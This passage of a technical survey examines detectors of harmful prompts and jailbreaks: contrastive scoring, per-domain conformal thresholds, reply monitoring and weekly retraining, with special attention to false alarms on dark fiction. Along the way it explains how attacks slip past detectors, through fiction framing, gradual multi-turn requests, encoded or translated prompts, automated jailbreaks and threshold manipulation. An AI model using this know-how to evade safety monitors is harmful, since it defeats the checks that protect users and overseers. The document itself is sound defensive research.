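Subject alone is a poor way to define a domain, because how people ask also matters. He et al. compared the same 895 harmful chemistry prompts with several harmless collections. Their probe on Llama reached a log-space AUROC of 99.87% against exam questions from MMLU, 81.19% against the harder science questions in GPQA, and 68.00% against chemistry questions that real users had put to a chatbot. A builder who used only exam questions to represent chemistry would have thought the false-positive problem was solved. Prompts from the service's own users, or from a public log such as WildChat, are therefore a better source than textbooks.

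The reference set also needs dark fiction, because a few thousand requests for birthday poems would not cover the novelist's prompt, which has violence, a narrator and an assigned voice. Dark stories are the hardest prompts to check. An automatic filter could remove harmful requests disguised as fiction, but if it has the usual false alarms, it will also remove the legitimate murder scenes that the builder wanted to add, so a person probably has to read these prompts.

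Other languages may need less attention. He and colleagues trained one version of their probe on English alone and another on the same amount of multilingual data. On text in other languages, the English-only probe had an AUROC of 99.66% and the multilingual one 99.74%. Unlike T3's language test, this one included harmless prompts in the other languages. But it covers only biology, and ordinary AUROC can hide many false alarms, as the SWiM figures show.

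The number of prompts needed per domain depends on the score. T3's AUROC levelled off at about 0.90 with 1,000 reference prompts, and 500 were enough for good results on most benchmarks. These results show how many prompts it takes to describe a few similar sources, and adding more prompts from those sources would not cover a missing domain. Computing a separate Mahalanobis distance for each domain takes more data. With 1,024 coordinates, a domain's covariance matrix can be inverted only if the domain has at least 1,025 prompts, so small domains need heavy regularisation or a shared matrix.

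Measuring each domain's false positive rate requires additional held-out prompts. If a detector flags none of 300 harmless stories, the true rate for such stories is probably below 1%. With only 30 stories, the true rate could be nearly 10% even if the detector flags none.

### Leaving one domain out

A builder can estimate how the detector will treat an unforeseen kind of prompt by applying Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test to whole domains. The builder removes one domain at a time, sets the threshold on the rest, and measures the false positive rate on the removed domain. A high rate means that the remaining domains do not represent the removed one. The highest rates also give a rough idea of how often the detector will wrongly flag prompts from domains nobody anticipated.

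The removal has to be thorough. If the builder removes crime fiction but leaves thrillers in, the measured gap will be much smaller than the gap for a service without any fiction. Copies of the same prompt in different collections cause the same problem, so the builder should remove duplicates first.

A detector can have a low false positive rate and still miss harmful prompts. In the one-dimensional example, when fiction is left out of the reference set, the detector with separate domains flags 79% of crime fiction. The pooled detector flags almost none, but it also passes nearly every harmful prompt around 4, which this test does not measure. The builder therefore needs to measure a detection rate alongside every false positive rate, using harmful prompts in the same form as the domain in question. After adding fiction, the builder should test harmful requests written as stories, because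 a test on plainly worded attacks could miss the loss in detection entirely.

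## Scoring against harmful as well as harmless examples

A wider reference set lets more harmful prompts through because a one-class detector has no information about where harmful prompts lie. A contrastive detector adds a second reference set of known harmful prompts and flags a new prompt if it lies closer to that set than to the harmless one. A sonnet about customs tariffs is far from both sets, so being unusual is no longer enough to get it flagged.

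### From two distances to a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule shows why this is the right comparison in principle. In the notation used earlier, the odds that a prompt is harmful are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\log\frac{p_h(x)}{p_s(x)}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The last term depends only on the share of harmful prompts in the traffic, so it is the same for every prompt and only shifts the threshold. The other term, the log-likelihood ratio, alone determines how prompts are ranked. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate detects more harmful prompts than a threshold on this ratio.

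*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* estimates the ratio from distances. Suppose the vectors of harmless prompts follow one normal distribution and those of harmful prompts follow another. The logarithm of a normal density is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, less a term for the size of the covariance matrix. Subtracting one log density from the other gives

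$$\log\frac{p_h(z)}{p_s(z)}=\tfrac12\left(D_s^2-D_h^2\right)+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_s|}{|\Sigma_h|},$$

where $D_s$ and $D_h$ are the distances to the harmless and harmful centres. The second term is a constant that the threshold can absorb, which leaves the difference between the squared distances.

Anything that adds equally to both squared distances cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For example, a recipe in English might lie 2 units from the harmless centre and 5 from the harmful one. If both reference sets are in English and translating the recipe into Swahili adds 144 to each squared distance, the distances become $\sqrt{4+144}\approx12.2$ and $\sqrt{25+144}=13$. A one-class detector would flag the translated recipe at 12.2, but the difference between the squares is still −21.

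The cancellation fails if the two sets differ along the unusual direction. Suppose the harmful set contains attacks in many languages, with the same centre but four times the spread. The language then adds only $144/16=9$ to the squared harmful distance, and the difference becomes $148-34=114$. The detector would flag the recipe because only the harmful set contains foreign-language text.

### Three cases

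The detectors in the paper subtract the distances without squaring them. The table applies this rule to three invented prompts, using a threshold of 0 for the contrastive score. For comparison, it also includes a one-class detector that uses only the distance to the harmless set, with a threshold of 3.

| Prompt | Distance to harmless | Distance to harmful | One-class verdict | Contrastive score | Contrastive verdict |
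|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual harmless request | 6 | 9 | flag | −3 | pass |
| Known kind of attack | 6 | 2 | flag | +4 | flag |
| New kind of attack | 5 | 8 | flag | −3 | pass |

The contrastive detector corrects the false alarm in the first row but misses the new attack in the third. Both prompts score −3, so no threshold on this score can separate them. The one-class detector catches the new attack only because it flags everything unfamiliar. The Neyman–Pearson lemma's guarantee does not cover this attack, because it applies only to harmful prompts that follow the distribution the builder estimated.

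Using plain distances also weakens the link to the likelihood ratio. Because $D_s^2-D_h^2=(D_s-D_h)(D_s+D_h)$, the plain and squared differences always have the same sign, so they give the same verdict at a threshold of 0. At any other threshold they can disagree. In the first Swahili example, the plain difference shrinks from −3 in English to about −0.8. A harmful request with the two distances reversed would fall from +3 to about +0.8, so a detector with a threshold of 1 would catch it in English and miss it in Swahili. The paper describes its score as monotonically related to the true ratio, which is too strong a claim, though the score is a reasonable approximation.

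### Representational Contrastive Scoring, step by step

Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), the paper's method, begins by choosing a layer of the protected model. The researchers use SGXSTest, a set of 100 pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording, one harmless and one harmful. They rank the layers by the average of three rescaled measures: the width of the gap that a linear classifier can put between the two groups, how tightly each group clusters, and the distance between the group centres relative to the spread within the groups. The top layers are 14 to 16 of 32 in LLaVA and 20 to 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers describe these as middle layers, though Qwen's are about three quarters of the way up. The ranking correlates above 0.8 with detector performance at each layer, and ranking LLaVA's layers with unpaired prompts from Alpaca and AdvBench gives nearby layers.

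The next step compresses the last token's hidden state, 4,096 numbers in LLaVA, to 256. A small neural network $g$ learns this projection from two penalties. Leaving out the networks' inputs for brevity, the first is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dataset}}=\sum_{\text{same source}}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert_2+\sum_{\text{different sources}}\max\left(0,\,m_d-\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert_2\right).$$

It pulls prompts from the same collection together and pushes prompts from different collections at least $m_d$ apart. The second penalty,

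$$\mathcal L_{\text{sep}}=\max\left(0,\,m_s-\lVert\mu_{\text{harmless}}-\mu_{\text{harmful}}\rVert_2\right),$$

pushes the centres of the harmless and harmful prompts apart and gets five times the weight of the first.

Training a network to recognise collections helped on this paper's test. Without the first penalty, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 96.9% to 89.2%. Fomin's results suggest that such training could still be risky, because the directions that identify a collection overlapped with those that indicate harm.

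Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) then fits a separate normal distribution to each collection. Its score is the distance to the nearest harmless collection minus the distance to the nearest harmful one:

$$s_{\text{MCD}}(z)=\min_{a\,\in\,\text{harmless}}D_M(z;\mu_a,\Sigma_a)-\min_{b\,\in\,\text{harmful}}D_M(z;\mu_b,\Sigma_b).$$

If a prompt lies 7, 6 and 9 units from three harmless collections and 2, 5 and 8 from three harmful ones, its score is the smallest harmless distance minus the smallest harmful distance, or $6-2=4$. The covariance terms depend on which pair of collections is nearest, so they no longer form a single constant. MCD drops them, and as a result it matches too many new prompts to collections whose prompts are widely scattered. In another trial, the researchers replaced the collections with eight automatically formed harmless clusters and a single harmful one, which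 raised accuracy from 90.9% to 92.2%. They kept the original design because they had seen this result on the test data.

K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) uses the nearest-neighbour distance to each set instead:

$$s_{\text{KCD}}(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}^{\text{harmless}}\rVert_2-\lVert z-z_{(k)}^{\text{harmful}}\rVert_2 .$$

The density of prompts around $z$ is roughly proportional to $k/(n\,r_k^{\,d})$, where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, $n$ the size of the set and $d$ the number of dimensions. With sets of equal size, the log-likelihood ratio is therefore about $d(\log r_k^{\text{harmless}}-\log r_k^{\text{harmful}})$. KCD again uses the plain difference between the distances, which has the same sign. The paper sets $k$ to 50, so adding only 30 stories would do little good, since a new story's fiftieth neighbour would still not be a story.

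The researchers choose the threshold that maximises a mixture of balanced accuracy and F1 on held-out prompts from the training collections, so the procedure sets no limit on the false positive rate.

### Results on LLaVA and Qwen

The training data contain 1,000 harmless prompts, from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and MM-Vet, and 1,000 harmful ones. The test set combines 900 attacks with the 1,000 harmless prompts from VizWiz, FigTxt and XSTest, of which JailDAM had flagged 27.1%. Some of the attacks are FigStep, a type absent from training that puts the harmful instruction into a picture. The researchers also built JailDAM-RCS, which adds a second autoencoder trained on harmful examples and subtracts its reconstruction error from that of the autoencoder trained on harmless examples.

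The table gives the results in percent. For KCD and MCD, each entry is the mean and standard deviation over 20 training runs at the layer where that detector's average false positive rate is lowest.

| Detector | Protected model | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | any | 78.9 | 70.6 | 27.1 |
| JailDAM-RCS | any | 91.5 | 93.4 | 24.4 |
| KCD | LLaVA | 97.7 ± 0.9 | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 10.1 ± 6.1 |
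| MCD | LLaVA | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 97.2 ± 1.1 | 15.2 ± 5.2 |
| KCD | Qwen | 96.3 ± 3.5 | 96.1 ± 2.7 | 17.8 ± 7.4 |
| MCD | Qwen | 98.1 ± 0.6 | 98.2 ± 0.8 | 24.2 ± 4.9 |

The two JailDAM rows give the cleanest test of the contrastive idea, because the encoder stays the same and only the harmful side is new. AUROC rises by 12.6 points. At the chosen thresholds, though, the second autoencoder mostly reduces missed attacks, which is not the problem the paper set out to solve. False alarms fall only from 271 to 244 per 1,000 harmless prompts. A higher threshold would presumably trade some of the extra detection for fewer false alarms.

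KCD cuts false alarms substantially on LLaVA. HiddenDetect, the earlier detector with the fewest false alarms on that model, flagged 16.8% of the same prompts. But KCD's standard deviation is 6.1 points, so a builder who trains the projection once could easily get a rate of 4% or 16%. The best of the 20 runs flagged 1.7%. The researchers attribute this spread to the projection network, which has about a million parameters and only 2,000 training examples, and they expect more data to reduce the variation.

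MCD's results on LLaVA suggest that the threshold also contributes to false positives. MCD's AUROC has a standard deviation of only 0.1 between runs, so the ranking of prompts is stable, but its false positive rate varies by 5.2 points. The threshold is set using familiar collections, and the scores of unfamiliar prompts evidently shift relative to it between runs. MCD thus has the same calibration problem as one-class detectors, even though it uses many harmful examples.

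Training on harmful examples does not guarantee a good detector either. Logistic regression trained on both harmful and harmless prompts, using embeddings from the separate encoder FLAVA, reached an AUROC of only 61.7%. The paper concludes from this that a detector needs the protected model's internal states. But JailDAM-RCS reaches 91.5% with CLIP, another separate encoder, which is evidence against that conclusion.

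Nearly half of the test prompts are harmful. KCD's average true and false positive rates on LLaVA imply a precision of about 89% on this test, but under 9% in a service where 1% of prompts are harmful. The researchers reply that a service can set the threshold for a false positive rate below 1%, and that an AUROC near 99% implies good detection at that rate too. That may be true, but on biology prompts the SWiM probe had a high AUROC and still performed poorly at low false positive rates.

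### Fiction and missing kinds of attack

For a novelist, the choice of harmful examples may matter more than the formula. The harmful training set includes 150 prompts from DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in which role-play is common, while the harmless set consists of general instructions, conversations and image questions. A request for a murder scene with an assigned narrator could therefore lie 6 units from the harmless set and 4 from the harmful one, and be flagged with a score of +2. Role-play would then vary mainly on the harmful side, like Swahili in the second version of that example. The builder can counter this by adding harmless role-play to the harmless set. None of the three harmless test collections contains long creative requests, so the 10.1% doesn't show how serious the problem is.

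The new attack in the third row of the invented example also has a real counterpart. The researchers tested RCS on SafeMTData, a set of conversations in which each request looks innocent but the user gradually works towards something harmful. Accuracy was 11.2% when the training data contained no such conversations. The researchers then added as many as 50 of them to the training data, using 100 test samples and five runs at each step. Performance rose sharply after 5 to 10 examples, and results on the original test stayed about as good.

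The paper attributes the initial failure to the conversations' closeness to harmless prompts. If that is right, a one-class detector would also have missed them, so the contrastive score is not the only cause of the miss. New attacks don't always escape detection. The detectors caught well over 90% of all test attacks, even though these included an unfamiliar type, presumably because many new attacks are close to old ones.

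The quick recovery may have a side effect. If nearly all the gradually developing conversations in the training data are attacks, the detector might learn to flag that format, as Fomin's probe may have done with emails. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the original harmless test prompts are single questions. A tutor's long exchange with a chemistry student would be a good test.

The researchers also give a mathematical bound on the number of examples needed. The bound contains a constant that they did not measure, and it matches their results only if that constant is between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than the bound.

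### The centre of the safe examples

Harmful and harmless prompts in these tests often differ in topic and source, which makes it hard to tell how much a comparison set contributes by itself. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) controls for this by comparing safe and unsafe replies to the same questions. The study covers replies rather than prompts, and it tests a very simple one-class score, the cosine similarity between a reply's embedding and the average embedding of safe replies. Other researchers had proposed this "safe prototype" for detecting sleeper agents, models that misbehave when a hidden trigger appears.

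The average of the safe examples gives a location, but not the direction from unsafe to safe. Suppose the average safe vector has length 0.6 and the average unsafe vector points the same way. If the unsafe average has length 0.3, safe replies are on average more similar to the prototype, but if it has length 0.9, unsafe replies are. The safe examples are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies. The difference between the two averages, $\mu_s-\mu_u$, points from unsafe to safe, but computing it requires unsafe examples.

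Kadadekar tried both scores with four encoders. People had labelled the replies in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, while a jury of language models had labelled those in Aegis 2.0, where the safe and unsafe replies also answer different questions. The ranges cover the four encoders:

| Collection | AUROC, safe prototype | AUROC, safe average minus unsafe average |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.509–0.545 | 0.588–0.622 |
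| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.457–0.501 | 0.668–0.738 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.358–0.405 | 0.754–0.793 |

The safe prototype was close to useless on the human-labelled replies, and on Aegis it tended to rate safe replies as more harmful than unsafe ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reply length alone (AUROC 0.595) separated safe from unsafe replies better than the prototype did with any encoder. The comparison set improved the results in all twelve cases, but not enough for a working filter. With thresholds meant to catch 95% of unsafe replies, the prototype flagged 94% to 96% of the safe replies in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the comparison score flagged 74% to 85%. On BeaverTails, both flagged more than 90% of the safe replies.

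In theory, a service could avoid labelling harmful examples by using its ordinary traffic as the comparison set, because the average of mixed traffic differs from the safe average by $\pi_u(\mu_s-\mu_u)$, where $\pi_u$ is the unsafe share. This difference points in the right direction, but it is tiny when few examples are unsafe. When Kadadekar used unlabelled pools that were 29% to 57% unsafe, AUROC ranged from 0.563 to 0.710. With pools that were 5% unsafe, AUROC stayed within 0.063 of chance. Using between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe replies, depending on the collection, gave an AUROC between 0.571 and 0.791. Harmful requests are rare in most real traffic, so a small labelled set is the safer choice.

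Kadadekar limits the conclusion to cosine similarity with a single average and doesn't extend it to Mahalanobis detectors.

### Two reference sets during the reply

*TrajGuard* applies the contrastive score while the model writes its reply. It fits one normal distribution to the hidden states of 8,000 harmless instructions and another to those of 10,000 malicious ones. For every new token, the system computes the hidden state's distance from the harmless distribution minus its distance from the malicious one at eight layers, then averages over layers and recent tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the reply and asks a language model, by default the protected model itself, whether the text so far is unsafe. If the answer is no, the system resets the score and the reply continues.

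On the open model Vicuna 7B, the average success rate of twelve jailbreak methods fell from 75% to 5%. The false positive rate stayed at zero on Alpaca and rose by 1.5 percentage points on XSTest, from 37%. That starting rate presumably reflects harmless questions that Vicuna refuses on its own.

The judge is the main reason the increase is low. When the researchers removed the judge and used only the distances, the false positive rate on XSTest and Alpaca combined rose by 18.4 points. When they removed the distances and called the judge every 40 tokens, it rose by 1.0 point, the same as for the full system in that experiment. The distances shorten the delay per reply (190 milliseconds, compared with 750), but the two reference sets alone did not keep false positives low. The distance score triggered the judge 47 times per 100 XSTest questions and 6 times per 100 Alpaca instructions, even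 though its threshold was above 99.5% of the scores from harmless validation data.

Monitoring the reply could still help with fiction. The prompt for the chemist's poisoning scene may be ambiguous, but the reply will show whether her speech contains usable instructions. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker asks for a survival guide inside a science-fiction story and dictates an opening line about manipulating people. The distance score triggered the judge after 16 tokens, and the system stopped the reply.

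The system intervened after 18 to 33 tokens on average against most attacks, but it needed about 86 against DeepInception, which relies on complex role-play. DeepInception still succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts on the four main models. The false positive tests include no comparable set of harmless stories. The researchers expect that specialised fields such as medicine and law may need new reference data, so a second reference set does not remove the need for broad coverage in the first.

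## Thresholds and reference sets that adapt

A detector with one threshold for all prompts can flag some kinds of harmless prompt far more often than others. Mohammad and Bayazıt ran HERALD on seven collections of harmless prompts. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama as the protected model, it flagged 5.3% of Alpaca's everyday instructions but none of the programming or mathematics problems. The average over the seven collections was 1.2%, which hides this difference. Builders can address the difference by setting a separate threshold for each domain, recomputing thresholds as traffic changes, or retraining the detector on the prompts it receives.

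### A threshold for each domain

To set separate thresholds, the builder sorts the harmless calibration prompts by domain and scores them. Suppose a domain has $n$ such prompts and the builder tolerates a false positive rate of $\alpha$. The threshold is the score in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags a new prompt only if it scores higher than that. With 500 stories and a rate of 1%, $501\times0.99=495.99$, so the threshold is the 496th score and four of the stories lie above it.

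With 99 stories, the threshold is the highest score, and a new story from the same source has a 1% chance of exceeding it. With 98 stories, the threshold would be the 99th score, which doesn't exist, so the detector can keep the guarantee only by flagging nothing. A 1% false positive rate therefore requires at least 99 harmless examples in every domain, a 5% rate requires 19, and a 0.1% rate requires 999.

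*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calculates how high the error rate in a rare group can be when only the average is limited. If the average error rate is at most $\alpha$ and a group makes up a share $p$ of the total, the rate within the group can reach $\alpha/p$. The paper studies AI agents' calls to software tools, where each argument has a role, such as the recipient or body of an email. Arguments that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the data, so an average limit of 1% allows an error rate of up to about 8% in that group. The paper's method limits missed attacks, not false alarms, but the same arithmetic applies to both. In the earlier example, fiction makes up 2% of harmless traffic, so a 1% limit on the average false-alarm rate allows a rate of up to 50% on fiction.

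With separate thresholds and a 1% limit, the error rate for these arguments was between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models. Methods with a single threshold had error rates as high as 21.2%. The stricter control also reduced the agents' measured usefulness to between 9.4% and 14.9%, compared with up to 43.0% for a single threshold. (The score in this comparison was computed with access to the attacker's text, so a real detector would do worse.) A builder who protects fiction from false alarms has the opposite problem, because more harmful requests get through.

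Some groups are too rare to have their own threshold. Passwords and other credentials had between 0 and 22 calibration examples per trial, far short of the 99 needed. Rahman and colleagues pool such groups under one threshold. A builder could pool screenplays, fan fiction and verse in the same way, but the 1% false positive rate would then be an average over the pool, and the rate for screenplays might be much higher than for verse.

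A threshold for each user is possible in principle, but it would need 99 prompts from that user that someone had confirmed as harmless. An attacker could also raise the threshold in advance by sending strange but harmless prompts.

### Who decides the domain

Software fixes the role of a tool argument, but a detector has to infer the domain of a prompt from the user's text. A wrong inference can cause either a false positive or a missed detection.

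In the invented example from earlier, everyday prompts need a threshold of 2.33 for a 1% false positive rate, and creative prompts need 5.49. Suppose a classifier mistakes one creative prompt in ten for an everyday one. The detector then applies the everyday threshold to those prompts and flags about 41% of them, which raises the false positive rate for creative prompts from 1% to about 5%. The builder can fix this by using the same classifier to sort the calibration prompts. The 1% rate then applies to prompts the classifier labels as creative, which may not be exactly the ones a person would call creative.

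Sorting the calibration prompts this way doesn't help the detector catch disguised harmful requests. In the example, the detector catches 75% of harmful requests at the everyday threshold but only 0.6% at the creative one. An attacker who can make a request look like fiction without changing its score will almost always get through.

A service can take this choice away from users by tying the threshold to the deployment. A company that runs a tool for novelists could ask for the creative threshold, while a bank's assistant would keep the everyday one. Users of the bank's assistant could not switch thresholds by mentioning a novel, but the novelists' tool would still apply a lenient threshold to harmful requests written as fiction.

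Some evidence suggests that false alarms cluster by deployment. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited monitors that predict whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in its data. A monitor that used only visible text raised two false alarms in the 75 AgentDojo test cases that contained safe attempts, a rate of 2.67%. Both were among the 14 such cases from a simulated Slack workspace, where the rate was 14.29%. Two false alarms are too few to measure the difference reliably.

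### Calibration prompts that are too alike

Even when the calibration examples come from the right domain, a threshold can fail if they are too similar to one another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tests a detector that compares an agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved and treats a close match as a sign that the agent is passing on a planted instruction. Some harmless tasks, such as quoting a message or filling in a template, also produce close matches.

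Xiao set the threshold on 192 harmless replies and tested it on 192 others. Both sets covered the same four kinds of task, but the second used new wording for the requests and new formats for the records. For each of two language models, the threshold flagged none of the calibration replies. On the new replies, it flagged 15 from one model (7.8%) and 69 from the other (35.9%). It also missed 18 of the 19 replies that did pass on a working instruction.

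The calibration replies came from 24 request templates, so they contained much less information than 192 unrelated replies would have. The 99 stories in the formula have the same weakness if three writers wrote them all.

Gao's AgentDojo thresholds also failed to carry over to the test cases, even though they were set using 100 separate cases. The limit on false positives was 10%, but the two main monitors that used the agent's internal states had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had a probability of about 0.2%. In other settings, the same procedure kept false positive rates under a 10% limit, with 2.0% for a monitor for high-stakes prompts and 8.7% for a monitor that predicted refusals.

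### Recalibrating with a margin

When traffic changes, a service can collect a fresh labelled sample and set the threshold again. This takes little work, since only one number changes, but results on a small sample may be better than results on the traffic it represents. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, add a margin to allow for this. Their monitor checks a model's output while the model is writing it. A separate model, the verifier, gives the text so far a safety score $s_t$ at every step, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a threshold $\lambda$.

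A safe output causes a false alarm if its lowest score is below $\lambda$. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of $n$ safe calibration outputs for which this happens, the method picks the largest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated false alarm rate. If $\lambda$ stops $j$ of the outputs, the left side equals $(j+1)/(n+1)$, so the margin amounts to counting one extra false alarm. With 500 safe outputs and a 5% limit, the threshold may stop 24 of them instead of 25. With 40 it may stop one instead of two. For false alarms this is the same rule as the one for separate domains, and a 1% limit again needs 99 examples.

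The guarantee of this method, conformal risk control, is an average over all the calibration samples that a builder might have drawn. A builder has only one. If the threshold is the most extreme of 99 scores, there is a 37% chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 1%, and a 5% chance that it exceeds 3%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that puts an upper confidence bound on the rate, so that the limit holds for all but a chosen fraction $\delta$ of samples. Gao gives the smallest number of independent examples for which a guarantee of this kind is possible:

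$$m\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For 95% confidence, a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 59 examples, and a 1% limit requires 299. One of Gao's data sets had only 23, too few even for a 10% limit. In that case the procedure sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm, and Gao rightly does not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

Schirmer and colleagues' method sets the threshold using each conversation's lowest score, so its limit on false alarms already accounts for how they add up over repeated checks, as they did in Liu's agent tasks. But the limit is an average over short and long conversations, and the monitor has more chances to stop a novelist who works on a chapter for fifty turns than someone who asks a single question.

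The experiments covered step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and two collections of harmful material. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and Anthropic Red Teaming contains longer conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. The comparison system, e-valuator, applies a sequential statistical test to the whole history of scores. The paper presents its main results in charts. The table gives approximate values for a false alarm limit of 20%, taken from *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research.

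| Task | Unsafe outputs caught, conformal monitor | Unsafe outputs caught, e-valuator | Share of output before alarm, conformal monitor | Share of output before alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

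The conformal monitor stayed within its false alarm limits on all tasks. Its detection rate depended mostly on the verifier. For FineHarm, the verifier was a small model trained on that dataset, while for Red Teaming it was Llama Guard, which was not trained to judge unfinished conversations.

A 20% limit would let the monitor stop up to one in five harmless conversations, far too many for a public service. The tests also provide little evidence about fiction. In the Red Teaming collection, a "safe" conversation is one in which the attacker failed, so the false alarm rate applies to unsuccessful attackers, not ordinary users. The margin protects only against an unlucky sample, so it would not have prevented the failures that Xiao and Gao found, where new examples differed from the calibration data.

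### Learning from unfamiliar prompts

AdaptiveGuard changes the detector itself. Yang and colleagues developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customers mostly type short questions. The training data therefore contain only prompts of under 100 characters, 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe. A novelist's prompt with a few sentences of plot would be longer than any of these.

The system's classifier labels prompts safe or unsafe. The system also computes the novelty score described earlier, which is the smaller of a prompt's distances to the safe and unsafe training prompts. If this score exceeds the 99th percentile of the training scores, the system uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to update the classifier on that prompt. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

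Yang and colleagues tested the novelty score on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 familiar prompts. It detected 95.5% of the jailbreaks with 96.8% precision, which implies that it flagged about 33 familiar prompts, or 3.5%, as unfamiliar. The threshold was meant to allow 1%. The rate was probably higher because the threshold was set on the training prompts, which a detector fits more closely than new ones.

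Yang and colleagues then gave the classifier up to about fifty examples of each type of jailbreak, one at a time, and tested it on fifty others. The classifier reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. Requests encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu took longer.

All 992 prompts available for updates and testing were real attacks, so "unsafe" was always the right label. In live traffic, some unfamiliar prompts would be harmless, such as murder scenes for a story, and the procedure has no human check between the novelty score and the update. If the system labels every unfamiliar prompt unsafe, a single false alarm can teach it to block similar stories. The detector in the earlier example of 10,000 daily prompts flagged 99 harmless prompts and 90 harmful ones, so more than half of its updates would use the wrong label.

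A detector that keeps learning may get worse at classifying familiar prompts. AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 of 85% on the 954 familiar prompts after its updates, and the score moved by no more than 0.4 points during them. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA gave 80%. Training only on attacks may have taught the fully updated guard to call almost every prompt unsafe. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, a guard that called every prompt unsafe would score 80.3%, because 640 of the 954 are unsafe.

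The 85% doesn't show how often AdaptiveGuard flags safe prompts either. If F1 is read the same way, the guard could have caught 74% of the unsafe prompts without flagging any safe ones, or caught 90% while flagging 44% of the safe ones.

In another test, one guard learned all ten types of jailbreak in sequence and caught every held-out example. Yang and colleagues conclude that it retained what it had learned about earlier attacks. But they describe testing the guard on each type right after updating it for that type, which doesn't show whether the final guard still recognised the first type.

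### Retraining every week

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) include harmless prompts in the updates. Their data set covers ten months of 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a log of real conversations. The jailbreaks are universal, meaning a user can combine the same text with any harmful request. To imitate how jailbreaks spread, the researchers sampled many of them according to their popularity on a website where users voted on them.

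The detector is a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. People label the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the detector labels the new prompts itself, adds them to the training data as though the labels were correct, and retrains on everything collected so far. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at two false positive rates:

| Training | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
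|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human labels, and Piet and colleagues attribute this to universal jailbreaks changing slowly. A detector that is nearly always right this week can correctly label next week's slightly different prompts.

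The result depends on having enough labelled data at the start. When people labelled only one week of prompts, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than a detector that never retrained (98.0%). Retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about also reduced detection, from 99.8% to 97.8%.

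Sudden changes in attacks are a bigger problem. The detector caught only 10% of successful attacks from AutoDAN and 14% from GCG, two automated methods missing from its training data. Piet and colleagues add a test that runs only when a model's reply looks harmful. It separates the user's framing from the request, puts ten other harmful requests into the same framing, and sends them to a language model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the framing is probably a universal jailbreak. This test caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks, and analysts could add the attacks it finds to the training data.

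The substitution test may work better for fiction than a distance measure. A murder scene shouldn't make a model answer ten unrelated harmful requests, and after a long story the model often continues the original plot instead of answering the substituted request, so it produces only one kind of harm. But Piet and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for stories.

The 0.1% in the table also doesn't show how often the weekly detector wrongly flags creative users. WildChat contains some fiction, but the researchers removed the harmless prompts from forums devoted mainly to role-play and world-building because they thought these might not represent normal use. They also needed the true labels to find the threshold that gives exactly 0.1%. A service that relies on its detector's own labels wouldn't know where to set it.

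### Harmful prompts in the reference set

Any detector that adds live prompts to its reference set will eventually add harmful ones it missed. General statistics has robust methods for this problem. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination usually makes a conformal threshold too lenient.

Suppose a detector uses 999 calibration prompts to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, so it flags any new prompt that scores above the tenth highest. If eight harmful prompts were included by mistake and have the highest scores, the tenth highest score belongs to the second-highest-scoring harmless prompt, and the false positive rate falls to about 0.2%. The detector then flags fewer novelists, but it also misses more attackers, because harmful prompts must score higher to be flagged. If ten harmful prompts have the highest scores,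 the threshold is the lowest of those ten scores.

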